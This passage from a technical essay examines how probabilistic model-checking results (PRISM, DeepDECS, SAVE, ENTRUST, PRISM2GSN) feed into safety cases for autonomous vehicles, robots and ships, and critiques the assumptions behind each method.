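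### When conditions leave the design domain

Better estimates of known rates do not help if the robot enters a situation that its model lacks. One response is to list the situations systematically. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) does this for a warehouse vehicle with a situation grid, a table of every combination of chosen conditions. Four yes-or-no conditions (passing through a door, static obstacle present, human present, other vehicle present) give 16 situations. Tests supply the probabilities of moving from each situation to another or to a failure, which turn the grid into a Markov chain.

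PRISM then calculates the probability of a failure in fewer than ten steps from each starting situation. The probability is highest, at 0.44, when only another vehicle is nearby. It is lowest, at 0.11, when an obstacle, a human and another vehicle are all present, which is lower even than the 0.20 for an empty aisle. Perhaps the vehicle is more careful in crowded places, but many of the inputs are round numbers, and the study looks more like a demonstration than a measurement of a real vehicle.

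The chain includes only 12 of the 16 situations. Proma and colleagues assume that tests never encountered the other four, in which the vehicle passes through a door with an obstacle in its path, and leave them out. The model therefore gives those four a probability of zero. Proma and colleagues point out that this could omit rare situations that are critical for safety. An engineer can use the grid to see which combinations are missing and test them deliberately, but it cannot reveal a condition that nobody included, such as a wet floor.

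SAVE, the method Vázquez and colleagues developed for an autonomous ship, extends the grid to operation at sea. Calinescu is not an author of either study. The ship's situations depend on how many vessels of two types are nearby and how soon a collision could occur. Before deployment, SAVE scores each situation by how far it misses the safety requirements. For example, if the required success probability is 0.96 and the model gives 0.85, the score is 0.11. At sea, the ship updates the probabilities from what it observes. If its current situation now violates a requirement, SAVE finds the situation with the worst score, blocks it and recalculates the scores. It repeats this until no violations remain or it has blocked the maximum number of situations, which was four in the experiments.

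Vázquez and colleagues tested 20 simulated variants in which random disturbances changed the probabilities enough to violate a requirement. SAVE removed all violations in 14 of them, whereas a fixed controller failed in all 20. The disturbances changed only how likely the ship was to move between situations already in the grid. A new kind of hazard would have no state in the model, so the ship would need another way to detect it.

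The requirements were also extremely weak. Over the next 50 situations, the probability of having too little time to avoid a collision had to stay below 0.99, and the probability of a near-collision had to stay below 0.95. If the risk is the same in every situation, the second limit allows a near-collision in about one of every 17 situations (5.8%).

The same limits make the improvement hard to judge. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the worst possible score against a limit of 0.95 is 0.05. In the variants printed in the paper, the scores for near-collisions run from about 0.035 to 0.05, so the predicted probability of a near-collision was at least 0.98. After SAVE blocked some situations, the probability was below 0.95 in the successful variants, but the paper does not give the new values.

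Whatever the limits, the result depends on what blocking a situation means. In the model, SAVE removes every move out of the blocked situation, including moves to a failure, and replaces them with a single move back to it. A modelled ship that enters the situation stays there forever and never collides, so the calculated risk falls even if the ship enters it as often as before.

Vázquez and colleagues equate blocking with a crash stop, an emergency manoeuvre to halt the ship, but they leave the implementation of crash stops to future work. A real ship needs time and distance to stop while other vessels keep moving, so a crash stop may not prevent a collision that was already close when the ship entered the situation. The model should therefore include the probability that the manoeuvre fails. Suppose a ship has a 10% chance of entering a dangerous crossing at each step, and a crash stop fails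 to prevent a collision in 20% of cases (again invented figures). Over 50 steps the ship is almost certain to enter a crossing. The model gives a collision probability of zero if blocking always works, but about 0.2 if failed stops are included.

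## How verification results fit into a safety case

In a safety case, engineers have to state premises openly and support them, including the premise that a crash stop always works.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, an argument and a context. A claim is a statement such as "the robot can stop within one metre". Evidence may be a test result, a proof or an operating record. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, usually through smaller claims. The context is the set of conditions the claim covers, such as dry concrete, since the robot may slide further on a wet ramp.

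Engineers in many industries draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard form of diagram. In GSN, a claim is a "goal" and a piece of evidence is a "solution". "Strategies" between them explain how the author divided a large goal into smaller ones. Arrows with solid heads connect a goal to its support, and arrows with hollow heads connect it to its context, assumptions and justifications. A diamond under a goal means that its support is still missing.

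*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of an assurance case for a heating system's software. The top goal is that the software is safe at all times. Three subgoals support it: the control function is safe, the monitoring function is safe, and the two are independent. If they were not independent, a single fault could disable both, and separate evidence for each function would not reveal this.

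A short argument for the warehouse robot might look like this:

```
Goal 1: The robot is safe enough to carry goods in this warehouse
  Context: the layout, the traffic, the robot's load and top speed
  Strategy: consider each hazard separately
  Goal 2: Collisions with other moving machines are rare enough
    Goal 3: Meeting the requirement makes them rare enough  (undeveloped)
    Goal 4: The controller meets the requirement in the model
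      Solution: PRISM result, P≥0.9 [ ¬collision U done ] is true
    Goal 5: The robot behaves like the model                (undeveloped)
  Goal 6: Every other hazard is under control               (undeveloped)
```

The PRISM result settles goal 4. It does not support goals 3 and 5, which connect the model to the warehouse.

### Choosing the requirement and its limit

Goal 3 depends first on whether the requirement describes the harm that matters. In the DeepDECS example, Calinescu and colleagues assume that collisions are not catastrophic and need to be limited only to reduce damage and delays. Their formula therefore treats a scraped bumper and a crushed foot as the same event. An engineer can distinguish them within the same method by assigning risk points to outcomes, as the team did for the inattentive driver. But someone still has to do a hazard analysis to identify the outcomes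 and rate their severity.

*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example of turning a hazard into a formula. The robot treats strawberries with ultraviolet light at night. (The York members of the team belong to a different group from Calinescu's.) An earlier hazard analysis found that, when moving between rows, the robot may switch off the light too late if it detects an approaching person only when they are less than 3.6 metres away. The analysis rated this hazard "critical" in severity and "probable" in occurrence.

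Adam and colleagues turned the hazard into a PRISM query for the probability that a person is within three metres while the robot is changing rows. The link from hazard to formula is clear, but the formula gives the probability for only one moment at a time. The probability that somebody gets hurt at some point during the night could be higher. Adam and colleagues also assumed the detector's accuracy, using 99% for a good detector and 40% or 70%, depending on distance, for an ordinary one.

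The limit needs its own justification. At 0.9, one journey in ten may include a collision, so a robot that makes 20 journeys a day could collide on two of them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a York guide that Calinescu co-wrote (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), suggests looking for an acceptable level of risk in the record of an existing system, published standards, and the views of people who know the setting. For the warehouse, the obvious evidence would be how often the present vehicles collide.

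It is easy to enter a stricter limit into PRISM, but the robot would need much more time to meet it. By the formulas and counts given earlier, raising the limit for ten legs from 0.9 to 0.99 would increase the robot's time per leg from about 15.5 units to 28.6. Without the classifier, the robot could avoid every collision by taking 30 units per leg, so at 0.99 the classifier is hardly worth using because it would save only about 1.4 units per leg.

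### Matching the model to the robot

Goal 5 is harder to support because the model can differ from the robot in several ways, including in its structure. The warehouse model fixes whether the robot is on a collision course before the robot sets off, so it omits cases where another machine turns towards the robot halfway along a leg. The team's best evidence on this point is its simulator test, but the same simulator supplied the data behind the model. The safety case still needs a trial with a physical robot, in which engineers could record how often the robot waits, how long each leg takes and how often it has a near miss, then compare those figures with the model's.

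Sampling error is easier to calculate. The 3.2% rate of verified misses (a verified "no collision" when the robot is on a collision course) comes from 180 errors in 5,621 inputs. If the inputs are independent, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.8% to 3.7%. That may sound precise enough. But take a nine-leg journey with the controller that proceeds only on a verified "no collision":

| Rate of verified misses | Probability of no collision over nine legs |
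|---|---|
| 2.8% | 0.913 |
| 3.2% (measured) | 0.901 |
| 3.7% | 0.886 |

The result meets the requirement of 0.9 at the measured rate, but not at the upper end of that rate's confidence interval. Other inputs affect the result even more. DeepDECS uses historical data to set the probability that a nearby machine is on a collision course at 0.25. If the true probability were 0.30, the result would fall to 0.877.

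Calinescu's team has ways to deal with uncertainty in measured numbers, including the confidence intervals in the taxiway study and the interval estimates for the underwater robot. The safety case would need an interval for every measured number and would have to carry them all through to the final probability. Collecting more data would narrow the intervals, but it may take less work to choose a more cautious controller that meets the requirements even at the worst value in each interval.

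The interval calculation assumes independent test inputs, and the model makes a similar assumption about the robot's repeated looks. After each wait, the model draws a new situation and a new classifier error, but in a real aisle the same machine may still be there. If that machine stays on a collision course for five looks, and each look independently has a 3.2% chance of a verified miss, the chance of at least one miss is 15%. If the classifier instead either always misses that machine or never does, the chance stays at 3.2%. Dependence can therefore make the real risk higher or lower than a model's estimate, and data are needed to determine which.

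An engineer can add states to the model for a machine that lingers. Errors that persist from one observation to the next are harder to add, because the error probabilities in DeepDECS depend only on the true class and not on earlier mistakes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* partly addresses this by using separate error models for different conditions, so a dark aisle can reduce accuracy at every observation.

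The York guidance has the same problem. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote over consecutive camera frames to compensate for errors in single frames. With three independent frames that are each right 80% of the time (an invented figure), the majority is right about 90% of the time. If the three frames are always right or wrong together, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The evidence missing for both the vote and the warehouse model is a set of labelled sequences in which the network is shown the same object several times.

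### Guarantees in a new environment

Even a very large test set represents only the conditions that produced it. In the DeepDECS simulator, the other machine starts at a random point in an area of 20 by 10 units and moves at any speed up to twice the robot's. Forklifts, by contrast, keep to aisles and slow down at corners. The classifier may be more or less accurate with forklifts, and it is impossible to tell which from the 180 errors.

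In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) make this objection to a family of methods in which they include DeepDECS. Each method assumes that perception errors follow a known pattern, then proves a property of the system. But vision systems are sensitive to changes in their surroundings, so the assumption can be false in a new environment, and the proof then no longer supports the guarantee.

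To remedy this, they first replace each measured error probability with a confidence interval. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of success that any values within those intervals allow. Finally, they collect new data where the system will work and calculate how likely the new error probabilities are to lie within the original intervals. The resulting guarantee consists of a minimum probability of success and a degree of confidence that this minimum still applies.

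In another invented example, a new warehouse supplies 500 labelled encounters on a collision course. If the classifier gives a verified "no collision" in 30 of them, or 6%, the probability that the true rate lies between 2.8% and 3.7% is below 1%, and the old guarantee should not be used there. If it gives that result in 16 of them, matching the original 3.2%, the probability is still less than half, because 500 encounters are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Low confidence can therefore mean that the environment is different or only that the sample is small.

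When Peper and colleagues tested the method in simulation on an agent steering towards a waypoint, confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four trials under unchanged conditions. It was zero in ten trials with a large shift in the sensor errors, where the agent succeeded in about half its runs at best. They left out smaller shifts because they could not classify them conclusively, although an operator would be most likely to overlook those.

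These confidence figures are medians over all the model's states. Peper and colleagues prefer the median because the worst state often has too little data to be informative. But nearly half the states could have zero confidence without affecting the median, and those might be the states closest to a collision. A safety case would have to examine them separately.

In the DeepDECS line of work, *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* comes closest to addressing this problem. It calculates a new controller when the network changes, but it needs new error measurements to do so. Like the method of Peper and colleagues, it therefore depends on somebody knowing the right answers in the new environment.

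### Adding evidence while the system runs

A programmer can introduce errors when translating a correct controller model into code. ENTRUST, the method that Calinescu and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this translation by using a trusted virtual machine to execute the model directly. To show that the tools are reliable, the team runs a suite of tests on the virtual machine and cites the model checkers' long record of use. This is reasonable evidence, but it does not cover the robot's sensors, motors or processor, so engineers still need to test the whole robot on its real hardware.

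ENTRUST is for software that changes its own settings as conditions change, so some of the evidence cannot exist before deployment. One example is an underwater vehicle with three sensors whose measurement rates vary. For every 10 metres it travels, the vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements, and its sensors may use at most 120 joules. If the controller cannot find suitable settings within two seconds of a change, it must stop the vehicle.

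The team can check the stopping rule in advance with UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with timing. The other two requirements depend on rates that are unknown before the mission, so the safety argument has placeholders for their evidence. During the mission, the controller measures the rates, enters them into a Markov chain and uses PRISM to check the possible settings. It then fills the placeholders with the results for the settings it has chosen. It also keeps each version of the argument, so an auditor can later see why the vehicle was using a particular speed and set of sensors.

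For the warehouse robot, the same approach would keep the evidence for goal 4 up to date. It would not support goal 3, because ENTRUST assumes that the requirements are correct. ENTRUST also assumes that the underlying vehicle works properly, and the rest of the safety case has to justify both assumptions.

### The argument for the neural network

AMLAS covers the part of the argument about a machine-learning component. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a GSN pattern, a reusable argument with gaps for a particular system's details. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system, reports 34 evidence documents.

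DeepDECS needs a test set that represents the ODD. In the data stage of AMLAS, engineers argue that they have one. Hawkins and colleagues ask for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a network that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, complete data would have to cover 16,856 combinations. If a systematic check found no early-morning picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain, for example, the engineers would have to collect one or explain why the gap is tolerable.

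DeepDECS can provide direct evidence for the AMLAS requirement that the whole system stay acceptably safe when the network makes foreseeable errors, because its model checking includes those errors. It also makes better use of robustness checks than a safety case normally could. Hawkins and colleagues warn that proof that a network is robust to tiny changes in pixel values is little evidence of how it will perform in rain. DeepDECS relies only on the measured accuracy of predictions that pass the check, not on the proof.

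Hawkins and colleagues want verification data to concentrate on difficult cases, to find where the network fails, but DeepDECS needs difficult cases to be as common in the test set as they are in operation. Engineers who counted errors on data weighted towards difficult cases would probably overestimate the error rates in operation, so they need two test sets or a way to reweight one.

The AMLAS verification pattern includes a goal that any formal model represents the network well enough and that the assumptions about its surroundings are valid. This is where a PRISM result most needs supporting evidence or argument, but the guidance marks the goal as undeveloped, like the similar goal 5 in the warehouse argument.

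### Generating arguments from PRISM results

Copying results into an argument by hand can introduce mistakes. The DeepDECS paper lists 180 errors in the confusion matrix but uses 242 in the calculation below it. Dhaminda Abeywickrama, Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis of the University of Manchester and Frederic Wheeler of the engineering company Amentum automate this step in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025).

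Whenever an engineer saves a file of PRISM requirements, their software tool, PRISM2GSN, runs the model checker and rebuilds the GSN argument from the results. The argument has one goal for each requirement, with the PRISM result as its solution. The team demonstrated the tool in November 2025 on a model of a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation reaches a warning level and stops when the radiation becomes critical.

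The demonstration involved no physical robot and covered only the design stage. The team still adds the markers for later evidence by hand, and leaves for future work both monitoring during operation and updates after changes.

Automation keeps the argument in step with the results, but it cannot ensure that a formula expresses the claim beside it. One requirement in the paper carries the description that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its cautious mode. The formula is

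P≥1 [ F (rad=1 & sw=1) ]

The formula instead requires that, with probability 1, a mission eventually encounters warning-level radiation while the robot is in cautious mode. In the printed model, about seven missions in ten never encounter warning-level radiation, so the formula is false however well the robot responds. In another model, it could be true even if the robot sometimes ignored a warning, provided it responded to a later one. PRISM2GSN would attach either result to the same goal, so a person has to compare each formula with its description.

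Abeywickrama and colleagues also compare their approach with principles that the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published in September 2024, and find it consistent with them. This is their own assessment, and they do not report that a regulator has reviewed the argument. None of the other studies described here reports a regulator accepting, or an operator relying on, a safety case built around a probabilistic model-checking result. ENTRUST comes close in that its second example follows the workflow of a currency-trading system that a European brokerage uses, but the self-adaptive version was a proof of concept.
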